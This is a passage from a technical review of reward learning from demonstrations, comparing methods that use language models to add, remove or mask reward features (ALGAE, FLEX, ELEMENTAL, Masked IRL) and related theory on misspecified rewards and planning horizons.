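| Table, moved object | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Upright cup, moved goal | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
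| Upright cup, moved object | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Person, moved goal | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Person, moved object | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

ALGAE's lead is clearest in the grids and on the laptop task. With lava and water, it scored at least 0.99, while the two methods using a single list from GPT-4o scored between 0.72 and 0.90. On the task of avoiding a person, it did no better than the method that took both features and weights from GPT-4o. It scored 0.66 against 0.67 with moved goals, and both scored 0.53 with moved objects. Some of the other leads could be due to chance. For example, on the table task with moved objects, the scores of 0.65 and 0.56 have standard errors of 0.12 and 0.15, and standard errors estimated from three seeds are themselves unreliable.

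Peng and colleagues inspected the rewards that GPT-4o produced alone and found many irrelevant features, which they consider the main reason those rewards scored lower. They expected such features to do little harm on the upright-cup task, since a robot can keep a cup level while pursuing other aims. The reasoning is sensible, but the scores don't support it especially well, because ALGAE's lead was larger on the cup task than on the task of avoiding a person.

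If irrelevant features pick up false weights from a few demonstrations, guessed weights might do better than fitted ones. On the laptop task with moved goals, guessed weights scored 0.63 and fitted weights 0.53, a difference of only about one standard error. In the grids, fitted weights did at least as well.

The full-state reward did worse than a random trajectory in all three grids when the goal had moved. It seems to have learned where the demonstrator went instead of why. But if it was a weighted sum of raw coordinates, no choice of weights could have expressed distance to the stove. Its failure would then be as much evidence of harm from missing features as from superfluous ones.

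### Two missing features, and a robot on legs

The seven tests above each needed only one new feature. In two further tests, the list lacked two features: water and a dinosaur in one of the grids, and the laptop and the cup's orientation in the arm test. The normalised reward rose with each pass of the loop, so the loop can find a second feature after the first. The two methods that relied on a single list from GPT-4o did not improve, because they had no second pass. The tests do not show whether the loop would stop at the right time without access to the true features.

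Peng and colleagues also used Spot, a legged robot with an arm. Its three tasks were to approach a watering can closely enough to grip it, to hold the can at the right height above a plant pot, and to carry a wet rag without dripping on a textbook. A person steered the robot through each task three times. For the test scenes, the researchers changed the position of the can, the height of the pot or the position of the book.

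ALGAE scored higher than the method that took features and weights from GPT-4o, and by a wider margin than in simulation. Peng and colleagues attribute this to clutter, because that method's features included the robot's position relative to every object in the room. Each task had only three test scenes and three seeds. For safety, the researchers also restricted the robot to poses near safe zones, which limited the damage a bad reward could do and may have raised every method's scores.

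### The stopping test used information a robot lacks

Computing the distance in step 3 requires the true features, which a real robot does not have. Peng and colleagues name this as a limitation and use the distance as a stand-in for a person's judgement of the robot's behaviour, which they see as the ideal test.

In the worked example, the loop depends on the true features to detect the difference between the learned behaviour and the demonstrations. Its own list at first contained only the distance to the goal. If the loop had used that list to measure the difference, the result would have been zero, and it would have stopped before adding the stove.

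The robot could compare raw positions instead, but then a slight swerve in the owner's steering would count as a mismatch, and the loop would keep adding features to explain it. Comparing behaviour on the true features prevents both errors, because they always include the stove and never include the ball. ALGAE's results therefore show how well the loop works with a nearly perfect test, but give little idea of how it would work with one that an engineer could build.

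The same demonstrations were also used both to fit the reward and to decide when to stop adding features. With enough features, a reward can match the accidental details of three demonstrations, and it would then pass the stopping test. Testing on held-out demonstrations would reveal some of these errors, but it is hard to set any aside when there are only three.

No experiment isolates the effect of the stopping rule. An experiment could let the loop run past the point where it stopped and check whether the scores in new scenes fell. Without such a comparison, we cannot tell how much of ALGAE's lead comes from stopping early.

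The method that asked for all features at once also made GPT-4o guess what might matter from a description of the task, whereas ALGAE showed it a demonstration beside the robot's incorrect trajectory. That information alone might account for ALGAE's better features. A fairer comparison would show GPT-4o the same two trajectories and ask for a complete list of features. If the result matched ALGAE's, adding features one at a time would have contributed little.

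Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only rewards that are weighted sums of features, and that the method works only when the language model's assumptions agree with what the person wants. An owner who doesn't mind the stove but worries about a fragile ornament would get poor suggestions, especially if the ornament stood beside the stove.

### Wrong features stay on the list

ALGAE never removes a feature, so an early mistake remains in every later fit. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a successor called FLEX, in which the user corrects the robot in words. FLEX can add features, broaden ones that are too specific, and drop irrelevant ones. The paper compares FLEX with ALGAE, using GPT-4o for both.

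One set of tests used 9 × 9 grids with initial feature lists that were wrong in different ways. In the kitchen version, the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove", and the irrelevant object was a fridge. The table gives the average normalised reward for three of the tests across the kitchen grid and a similar grid with dangerous terrain.

| Features on the initial list (kitchen version) | Edits needed | ALGAE | FLEX |
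|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Add the stove | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Goal, stove, fridge | Drop the fridge | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Goal, fridge | Add the stove, drop the fridge | 0.59 | 1.00 |

The score in the last row is probably low because ALGAE often failed to add the stove when the irrelevant fridge feature was already on its list. If it had added the stove, it would have ended up with the same three features as in the second row, where it scored 0.95. An irrelevant feature may therefore do more harm by affecting which feature ALGAE adds next than through its own weight, perhaps because the robot's incorrect trajectory is harder to interpret when it partly reflects a false preference.

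In a longer test, a simulated arm carried coffee through five scenes, and each correction built on the feature list from the previous scene. In the first scene, the user mistakenly told the robot to go near a bowl. FLEX could later drop that feature, but ALGAE could not. ALGAE and the other comparison methods did worse as corrections accumulated, which the researchers attribute partly to the spurious features these methods had added.

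The fourth scene shows a weakness of any rule that stops when behaviour matches. A phone lay on top of the laptop. The robot's list had a feature for the laptop but none for the phone, and avoiding the laptop also meant avoiding the phone, so the user saw nothing to correct. In the fifth scene the laptop was gone, and the robot ignored the phone. The matching behaviour had hidden a missing feature, and in the worked example it hid an unnecessary one as well.

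The researchers also tested the adding step of FLEX in 105 trials and found nine errors (8.6%), counting wrong features, unnecessary additions and omissions. If errors were independent, about 36% of sequences of five corrections would contain at least one. The 8.6% error rate does not apply directly to ALGAE, because in FLEX the language model first judges whether the existing features already cover the user's correction. This judgement replaces the threshold ε and needs no true features, but it relies even more heavily on the language model.

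Twelve people then used FLEX, ALGAE and a third method in simulation. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, understanding what they meant and not disturbing parts of the task that were already right. The researchers told them which preference to teach and showed them the desired trajectory, so the study did not test how well people notice a mismatch on their own.

### Learning the whole reward as a program

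Another approach is to have the language model write the entire reward as a program, which the algorithm then improves by trial and error. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, apply this to demonstrations without a description of the task. Their method first asks a language model for a set of reward programs. It scores each program by how well it separates states in the expert's trajectories from other states:

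f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over other states

D(s) is an estimate, based on the reward r, of the probability that state s came from the expert. The language model then receives a program and states that it scored badly, and rewrites the program. The method keeps the highest-scoring programs for the next round. After several rounds, it trains a robot on the best program, adds the robot's trajectories to the non-expert states and starts again.

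In GRACE, as in ALGAE, the language model learns from the robot's own mistakes. If a robot arm found that it could earn a high reward by spinning, GRACE would add the spinning states to the non-expert examples, and the reward program would score badly until it stopped rewarding them. But GRACE runs for a preset number of rounds and does not check whether the robot's behaviour matches the demonstrations. It also needed about 2,000 calls to the language model for each simulated robot, while ALGAE needs two for each feature it adds.

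When trained on GRACE's rewards (with GPT-4o), four simulated robots that walk or hop earned between 77% and 97% of the true reward that they earned when trained on the true reward itself. Sapora and colleagues also tracked the score f on held-out trajectories in two other domains and report that the programs generalised well. As in Tien and colleagues' experiments, though, a reward can separate recorded trajectories accurately and still produce bad behaviour. When this happens, GRACE prompts for a version that rises steadily along the expert's trajectories, on the assumption that the reward gives too little guidance along the way. That would not remove a false weight on a feature that also rises along those trajectories.

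### Stopping when the task succeeds

A loop can also stop when the robot succeeds at the task, without using demonstrations. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, used this rule for tasks where a simulated agent must do several things in order, such as find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The simulator gives a reward only at the end, so an untrained agent rarely receives any. A language model (Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main experiments) writes a program that adds smaller rewards along the way.

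The loop trains an agent on the program for 500 short attempts, called episodes, and measures how often it completes the task. If the success rate is at least 95%, the loop stops. Otherwise, simple rules flag possible problems. For example, an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggests that the agent is collecting the smaller rewards without completing the task. The language model receives the results and any warnings, then revises the program. After at most three rounds, a new agent trains on the final program for 3,000 episodes.

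One early program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time. A test of task success detects this kind of error easily, because the agent has to act on the reward before the feature-adding loop can stop.

The table gives the average success rates at the end of full training, over ten seeds.

| Task | No added reward | One program, no revision | Revised program | Handwritten reward |
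|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, large grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Key in a corridor of rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in a wall of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

The revised programs did much better than the unrevised ones on the first two tasks, but the language model had also received better instructions for the revisions, including a list of common mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a comparison, with three language models on two tasks, in which the first program was written with the same instructions. The effect of revision ranged from a loss of 5.6 percentage points to a gain of 15.7, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Ten seeds per test are too few to show that revision is useless, but the results do show that much of an apparent gain from iteration can come from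 information available to the language model at the start. ALGAE's comparisons do not rule out this possibility.

In another control, Wang and colleagues used the same number of calls and episodes as the loop to generate two programs, revise each once without specific warnings, and keep the best of the four. This control had an average success rate of 98.4% on the key-and-door task, against 94.6% for the loop, and 61.7% on the corridor task, against 46.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. An engineer could try the same approach with features by asking for several short lists, fitting a reward to each and choosing among them, so that an early mistake would affect only one list.

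The automatic warnings were sometimes wrong. In a small test with three seeds, removing the rule that warns of high reward with low success raised the success rate in the corridor task from 71% to 100%. The rule also failed on simulated running robots, whose tasks have no completion point. Their recorded success rate was always zero and their reward was high, so the loop issued the warning in every round, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward.

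Checking task success and checking agreement with demonstrations detect different errors. A robot that carries the dishes to the sink past the hot stove completes the task every time, so a loop that stops adding features once the robot succeeds would accept its reward. Comparing the robot's route with the owner's would reveal the problem. But if the robot found a better route than the owner's, it would pass a test of task success, while a comparison with her demonstrations might reject it and lead the loop to add an unnecessary feature.

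## Removing or masking irrelevant features

ALGAE can add features but not remove them. Two later methods deal with irrelevant inputs already in the reward. ELEMENTAL lets a language model rewrite or delete features after each fit. Masked IRL keeps every input but penalises the reward for depending on those a language model has marked as irrelevant. In both methods, the language model can wrongly treat something the person cares about as irrelevant.

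### ELEMENTAL's loop

Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2025), in *ELEMENTAL*, use GPT-4o to write the features as a short program. Their method runs for three rounds, each with three steps:

1. GPT-4o receives the simulator's code for the task, a description of the task and a picture of the demonstration, and writes a program that computes the features.
2. A version of maximum-entropy IRL fits the weights, adjusting them five times while it trains a policy on the reward.
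3. GPT-4o receives the average feature values for the demonstration and the learned policy, along with the weights, and writes a new program. Its instructions suggest rescaling, rewriting or discarding a feature whose values do not match, and discarding or rewriting a feature with a near-zero weight.

Unlike ALGAE's stopping test, step 3 does not require the true features. But it compares behaviour only on the features GPT-4o has already written, so the numbers may show no mismatch when the stove is missing from the list. GPT-4o might still propose a stove feature from the picture.

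Chen and colleagues tested ELEMENTAL on nine tasks in the robot simulator IsaacGym, with five demonstrations per task from trained policies. They mainly compared it with EUREKA, in which a language model writes the whole reward, including the weights, from a text description. The table gives scores for five of the nine tasks. Higher is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

| Task | IRL without generated features | EUREKA | ELEMENTAL, no revision | ELEMENTAL | Simulator's own reward |
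|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 28.15 | 215.91 | 114.66 | 233.92 | 260.14 |
| Four-legged running | 0.88 | 6.88 | 5.05 | 8.49 | 7.00 |
| Two-legged running | 2.13 | 3.78 | 3.65 | 4.70 | 5.07 |
| Open a cabinet | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Turn an object in a robot hand | 0.01 | 11.12 | 0.02 | 22.97 | 23.70 |

ELEMENTAL did better than EUREKA on eight of the nine tasks, by an average of 42.3%. That average counts one task as a 100% improvement because EUREKA never produced working code for it. Each score is the best of three runs. For four-legged running, Chen and colleagues also report averages over three runs of 6.80 for ELEMENTAL and 4.44 for EUREKA.

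Revision clearly helped, but the experiments do not show how much of the benefit came from deleting features. The version without revision also had no way to add features, rescale them or correct errors in the code. In the paper's one detailed example, two-legged running, GPT-4o's first revision rescaled three features, added one and deleted none.

Chen and colleagues also changed the four-legged task by reversing the order of the inputs, reducing gravity or making the robot run backwards. ELEMENTAL's best scores on these three variants were on average about 47% higher than EUREKA's. However, the method seems to have learned a new reward for each variant, so the results show that the procedure works on unfamiliar tasks, but not that a reward learned in one setting has no false weights that would cause problems in another.

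### Why a near-zero weight is a poor test of irrelevance

The two-legged example also shows how unstable the weights can be. ELEMENTAL scales them so that their absolute values add up to 1.

| Feature | Demonstration, round 1 | Robot, round 1 | Weight, round 1 | Weight, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 0.549 |
| Uprightness | 0.94 | 0.99 | −0.107 | 0.253 |
| Facing the right way | 0.91 | 0.99 | −0.201 | −0.079 |

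Uprightness had the smallest weight in the first round, so a rule that removed the feature with the smallest weight would have deleted it. But after GPT-4o rescaled the features and added sideways speed, uprightness had the second-largest weight.

Part of the reason is how ELEMENTAL updates the weights. Each update adds changes whose absolute values sum to 1, then rescales the weights so that their absolute values also sum to 1. If the robot already matches the demonstrator on a feature, that feature's change is zero, and the rescaling can halve its weight. Four such updates would reduce a weight of 0.25 to about 0.016. A small weight may therefore mean only that the robot already matched the demonstrator on that feature.

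Correlation between features causes a more basic problem. In the training kitchen, an absolute-value penalty can leave a weight of zero on the stove feature. Deleting that feature then removes the only one that could have kept the robot safe once the ball moves.

According to *Dual Lasso Selector* (2017), the lasso tends to keep only one of a group of strongly correlated variables, even when all of them matter. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves that, when predicting a number, if two features are equally good stand-ins for an important hidden quantity, the lasso tends to select either one with equal probability. Once one feature is in the model, the other has little left to explain.

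With a squared penalty, correlated features share the weight. If the list contained eleven near-copies of the stove feature, each would get a weight of about −0.2, and a rule that deleted every feature whose weight was smaller than 0.25 in magnitude would remove them all.

A better test is to delete one feature, refit the others and see how much worse the fit becomes. In the training kitchen, deleting either the stove or the ball does not worsen the fit, but deleting both lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.37 per trip. The test keeps an engineer from deleting both features, but it does not show which one to keep. To decide, she needs trips with the ball moved, or knowledge of what the owner cares about. GPT-4o can supply such knowledge in ELEMENTAL, because its instructions ask it to consider discarding a feature with a small weight but do not require it to.

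Deleting small weights sometimes helps. It would have removed the weight of 0.02 on speed that made the robot race around the kitchen. But if the engineer had recorded speed in units of 100, the same preference would have had a weight of 2. To judge which weights are small, she should therefore multiply each one by the range of values its feature could take in use, not just the range in the demonstrations.

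### Penalising dependence on marked inputs

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, leave all the inputs in place. Their reward is a neural network that takes the robot's state and an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". For each instruction, GPT-4o goes through the state's inputs one by one and marks each as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). Training then minimises

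IRL loss + λ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with input j changed) − r(s)|

The loss adds a second term to the usual maximum-entropy IRL loss. This term raises the loss if the reward changes when an irrelevant input changes. It sums over the inputs and over the states in the demonstrations, and each change is a random number between 0 and 1. The constant λ weights this term against fitting the demonstrations.

For a linear reward, changing input j by a random amount ε changes the reward by θⱼε, which has an average size of |θⱼ|/2. The new term is therefore an absolute-value penalty on only the inputs marked irrelevant. In the training kitchen, if the language model marks only the ball as irrelevant, any positive λ gives the true weights, (−2.2, 0). If it marks only the stove, the weights are (0, −2.2), and the demonstrations cannot correct the mistake.

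Hwang and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm carrying a mug past a laptop and a person. The state had 19 inputs describing the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the positions of the person, laptop and table. Simulated users cared about up to five things, such as distance from the laptop or keeping the mug upright, and could like, dislike or ignore each one. That gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences. The researchers trained the networks on 40 of these, with up to 10 demonstrations each, and then briefly adapted them to 30 others. They measured how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two unseen trajectories.

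One alternative used the instruction only as an input to the network and needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL. Another, explicit masking, set the irrelevant inputs to zero and needed up to 33% more demonstrations.

Two experts guided a physical robot arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. Masked IRL's regret was 44.8% lower than that of the network without masks, and 59.4% lower when the researchers supplied perfect masks. However, the robot only chose among recorded test trajectories, so unlike the spinning arm, it could not search for new behaviour that exploited an error in the reward.

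### When the language model marks the wrong inputs

With perfect masks, explicit masking and Masked IRL both beat the network without masks. With GPT-4o's masks, explicit masking did poorly, especially with more demonstrations, while Masked IRL still did well. Hwang and colleagues suggest that explicit masking sometimes hid inputs that the reward depended on.

The kitchen example shows why a mistake does less harm with a penalty. Suppose the ball is beside the stove on half the owner's trips and across the room on the other half, which is enough to determine both weights. Suppose also that the language model wrongly marks the stove as irrelevant.

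| Treatment of the stove | Learned weights (stove, ball) | Probability of avoiding the stove, ball beside it | Probability of avoiding the stove, ball moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | (−2.2, 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.2 | (−1.33, 0.14) | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Set to zero | (0, 0.33) | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The calculation averages the loss over trips and applies the penalty once per trip. With the weak penalty, the demonstrations partly correct the mistake. Setting the stove feature to zero prevents this correction, and the robot now usually passes the stove in the original kitchen. A penalty with λ above about 0.72 would also remove the stove feature completely, so the penalty's advantage depends on choosing a moderate strength.

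Hwang and colleagues measured the masks' precision and recall on six simple preferences. Precision is the share of inputs GPT-4o marked as relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant inputs that it marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ("Stay away from the laptop") | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Vague ("Stay away") | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Vague, then clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 |

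Low precision leaves some irrelevant inputs unpenalised, while low recall penalises inputs that matter. With clear instructions, GPT-4o made only the first kind of mistake. If explicit masking failed because it hid inputs that matter, this must have happened mainly with more complicated preferences.

GPT-5 clarified each vague instruction by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points, much as ALGAE compares it with the robot's own trajectory. The clarified instructions were right 76.4% of the time. Hwang and colleagues trained the rewards on the most accurate of five attempts, which a developer could not identify without knowing the right answers.

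Marking raw inputs as relevant or irrelevant also has a limitation that better language models would not fix. A reward that keeps the robot's hand away from a laptop has to use the positions of both. But once the hand's position counts as relevant, the learned reward can penalise a particular spot on the table instead of closeness to the laptop. The training data have to prevent this, for example by including many arrangements of the objects. Hwang and colleagues used 20. When the laptop stayed in one place throughout the corrections, the models that Ngui and colleagues tested learned to avoid that place rather than the laptop itself.

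*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) accounts for the language model's uncertainty by querying GPT-5.2 several times about whether each candidate feature is relevant. If most answers are no, the method pulls the feature's weight towards a default value, more strongly when more of the answers agree. This reduces the effect of inconsistent answers, but a language model that gives the same wrong answer every time will look fully confident.

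### What omitting a valued feature can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a theoretical argument against short feature lists. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot receives a fixed reward that depends on only some of these attributes and optimises it as far as it can.

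One of their examples is a website that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of all four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), chosen here for easy arithmetic, and the reward includes only revenue and engagement.

| Stage | Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Reward | True utility |
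|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the incomplete reward helps at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce and a small gain in them is worth more than the diversity lost. Past the midpoint, the omitted attributes become scarce instead and further optimisation does harm, which a test partway through would not have revealed.

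Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. They also give conditions under which true utility eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, the conditions are that states too extreme in any direction are either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

These results concern attributes that the person values, so they apply when pruning removes the stove by mistake, but they don't justify keeping the ball. Even when the stove is removed, some of the assumptions are too strong for a kitchen robot, which can only do limited damage on one trip. But the basic mechanism still applies if the shortest route passes the stove, because a planner whose reward omits the stove gains no reward by taking a longer one. In Tien and colleagues' Feeding task, hiding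 salient inputs from the reward learner cut the success rate to 0.040.

The example also suggests that an engineer should not judge a feature's importance only by the demonstrations, because a person may show little concern for something that is currently plentiful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose updating the reward as conditions change, so that it always includes the attributes that matter most. They prove that this produces steady improvement if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. Holding the omitted attributes constant is another remedy in their model, but they acknowledge that this is hard when those attributes are numerous and unknown.

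### When removing an irrelevant input lowers accuracy

Deleting a truly irrelevant feature can also make predictions worse. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies linear prediction with fewer training examples than features. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and the model uses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

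Suppose the true rule is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0 and y = 2. A third input, s = z₁ + αz₂, is spurious because it adds no information to z₁ and z₂. Without s, the model learns y = 2z₁. With s, it can fit the example using smaller weights by learning y = z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. If α is between 0 and 4, this is closer to the true rule, so deleting s increases the error. Deleting s reduces the error if α is below 0 or above 4, and makes no difference if α is 0 or 4.

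Deleting one spurious input can also increase the model's reliance on another. In a second example, two spurious inputs each have a weight of 2/3, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1. With a squared penalty, the same would happen in the kitchen if a fridge, the ball and the stove always stood together. Each would have about a third of the weight, and deleting the fridge would raise the ball's share to a half.

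Khani and Liang found similar effects in neural networks. One network predicted whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing lipstick, with the presence of earrings as the spurious input. Another classified the left-hand digit in a pair, with the label of the right-hand digit as the spurious input. The two digits matched in 90% of the pairs.

| Test examples | Accuracy with spurious input | Accuracy without it |
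|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Earrings only | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| All digit pairs | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Same digits | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Different digits | 53.4% | 64.1% |

Removing the spurious input slightly lowered average accuracy but greatly improved accuracy where the correlation did not hold. When Khani and Liang kept the input and set it to the most misleading value for each photograph, accuracy fell to 66.7%, compared with 82.5% for the network without it.

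For a learned reward, the second comparison usually matters more, because new scenes and the robot's own planning can break the correlation. The theory applies best to a large network trained on a few demonstrations, where the data leave many weights undetermined. It applies much less well to a reward with three weights and a hundred varied demonstrations, and in the digit experiment the gap shrank as the training set grew. Even so, deleting an irrelevant feature may slightly worsen the score on held-out demonstrations from the original scene.

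### Keeping a doubtful feature and acting cautiously

Instead of deciding whether the stove or the ball matters, a robot can keep both possibilities open. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, developed this idea for rewards that an engineer writes by hand. They treat the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants, and assume only that it produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. The probability that the true weights are w is then

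P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the written reward, and φ̃ is the list of average feature counts when a robot follows the written reward in the training environment. The constant β represents how good the engineer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) accounts for the other rewards she could have written. If the training environment contains no lava, the lava count is always zero, so the written reward provides no information about lava's weight, whatever number the engineer put there.

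In one approximation, the calculation is the same as running IRL on β demonstrations with feature counts φ̃, so the method also works with real demonstrations. In the training kitchen, the robot would learn that the weights on the stove and ball add up to about −2.2 but would remain uncertain about how that total is split between them.

The robot uses this uncertainty by drawing a sample of possible weights and choosing the plan with the best worst-case reward. Planning with the average weights would discard the uncertainty, because the robot would choose the same plan if it were certain of those weights.

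Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds where lava appeared only after training. In one version, two sensors gave matching readings for every type of terrain during training, but later one classified lava as grass and the other as a target. A robot that followed the written reward literally could walk onto the lava if the reward relied on the wrong sensor. A robot using the cautious method went to a target that both sensors classified correctly. In a harder version, the robot had 50 raw measurements and no lava feature, and the method still helped. All methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained without examples of lava.

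Adding a constant to a feature for every option does not change which plan is best on average, but it can change which plan is best in the worst case. The robot therefore needs a reference point, and the average feature counts from training worked best in these experiments. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a later version of the method that looks for actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights.

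Caution also has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. It can also still make the wrong choice when every option carries some risk. With the ball moved, route C has one step beside the stove and route D has two steps beside the ball. If the whole weight of −2.2 might belong to either object, the worst case is −2.2 for C and −4.4 for D, so the cautious robot takes C, past the stove. It would be safe only if a third route avoided both objects.

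A better use of the uncertainty here is to ask the owner which route she prefers. If she chooses D, that one answer favours the stove-only reward over the ball-only reward by about 74 to 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be essential for correcting misspecified rewards.

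## Choosing reward complexity by cross-validation on demonstrations

To decide how many features to include, an engineer could fit a reward with each candidate feature list and keep the list whose reward best predicts held-out demonstrations. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) tested this kind of check in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but used it to choose how far ahead the learner plans, not how many features the reward has. Their work is still relevant to feature lists, because both choices affect how many different behaviours the learner can fit to the data.

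The discount factor γ sets the planning horizon to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. IRL algorithms usually plan with the demonstrator's own discount factor, γ₀. Xu and colleagues let the learner use a smaller one, γ̂, both to fit the reward and to plan with the fitted reward.

### What a planning horizon has in common with a feature list

Xu and colleagues measure complexity by counting the policies that are optimal under at least one possible reward for a given γ̂. They show that raising γ̂ can only enlarge this set. The set contains a single policy when γ̂ is 0. As γ̂ approaches 1, it can contain at least |S|(|A| − 1)^(|S| − 1) policies, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. That is about 10⁹¹ for a grid with 100 states and 9 actions. With so many policies to choose from, a learner can find many that match a few demonstrations, but most of these are wrong in other states.

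For the set to contain only one policy at γ̂ = 0, every candidate reward must have the same best immediate action in each state, a condition missing from the paper's definition. Without that condition, a reward could give one point for following any given policy. That policy would then be optimal at every discount factor, so the horizon would not limit the set.

A longer feature list enlarges the set of policies in a similar way. In the worked example, the robot chooses between routes A and B when the ball is beside the stove, and between C and D after someone has moved it. If the reward contains only the stove, the sign of one weight settles both choices, so the robot takes either A and D or B and C. If the reward also includes the ball, the weights can produce any of the four combinations. For ten such choices, one feature allows 2 patterns of behaviour, two features allow up to 20, and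 three allow up to 92.

The similarity applies only to overfitting, which means fitting accidental patterns in a small sample. Shortening the horizon doesn't remove any feature, so it gives no way to tell whether the owner was avoiding the stove or the ball.

### The bound and its two terms

The main theorem bounds the true reward lost by following the learned policy instead of the expert's:

loss ≤ [2R / (1 − γ̂)²] × √[ln(|S||Π| / 2δ) / 2N] + R(γ₀ − γ̂) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)]

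Here R is the largest possible reward per step, N is the number of demonstrated state-action pairs, and |Π| is the number of policies in the set for γ̂. The loss is for the worst starting state, and the bound is meant to hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

The term with the square root is the estimation error, which comes from learning the reward from limited data. It shrinks as N grows, and it rises with γ̂ because the set of policies grows and 1 − γ̂ gets smaller. The other term is the cost of planning too short. It equals R × [1/(1 − γ₀) − 1/(1 − γ̂)], the difference between the two horizons in steps. With γ₀ = 0.99, γ̂ = 0.9 and R = 1, that is 100 − 10 = 90. It disappears when γ̂ equals γ₀. (When they discuss their experiments, Xu and colleagues sometimes attribute overfitting to the second term of the bound, but in the theorem it belongs to the first.)

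One term rises with γ̂ and the other falls, so an intermediate value can give the lowest total. But the bound is too loose to locate that value. With 100 states, 100 pairs, R = 1, γ₀ = 0.99, 95% confidence and the very favourable assumption that |Π| is always 1, the bound is lowest at a γ̂ of about 0.26. Its value there is 99.3, when the most any policy could lose is 100. Reducing the bound to 50 would take about 550,000 pairs.

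The proof also has a gap. In the main text the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but the threshold derived in the appendix grows in proportion to √N. The derivation there allows a single pair to change the estimate by up to R/(1 − γ̂), however many pairs there are. The main-text result would need each pair's influence to shrink as 1/N. Xu and colleagues reply in the appendix that large errors become less likely with more data, but at a fixed confidence level a growing threshold is a weaker guarantee. The theorem is therefore best read as an explanation of the trade-off, and the evidence for the trade-off comes from the experiments.

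### The experiments

Xu and colleagues used four small simulated tasks, with ten randomly generated environments for each. Every state has nine actions, and the agent moves at random 10% of the time.

| Task | States | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, simple | 100 | 1 at each of 4 goals |
| Gridworld, hard | 225 | 1 at each of 6 goals |
| Objectworld, linear | 100 | 3 or 1 at an object, depending on its colour |
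| Objectworld, nonlinear | 100 | 1 or −1 near objects, depending on which colours are close |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the expert's state-action pairs into 80% for training and 20% for validation.
2. Draw 20 candidate discount factors at random between 0 and 0.99, the expert's own value.
3. For each candidate, learn a reward from the training pairs and compute the best policy for that reward with the same discount factor.
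4. Count the validation states in which the policy's action differs from the expert's, and keep the candidate with the fewest disagreements.

They ran this with Ng and Russell's original method, which finds the reward by linear programming, and with maximum-entropy IRL, for which they varied the number of steps in the plan, up to the expert's 20.

With limited data, disagreement with the expert generally fell as the horizon grew, then rose sharply. The best horizon was shorter than the expert's in all four tasks, for both algorithms and for every amount of data. Xu and colleagues also compared the chosen discount factor with that of an oracle, which trained on all the expert's pairs and checked its policy in every state of the environment. The two gave nearly the same number of errors throughout, while the expert's own discount factor gave clearly more.

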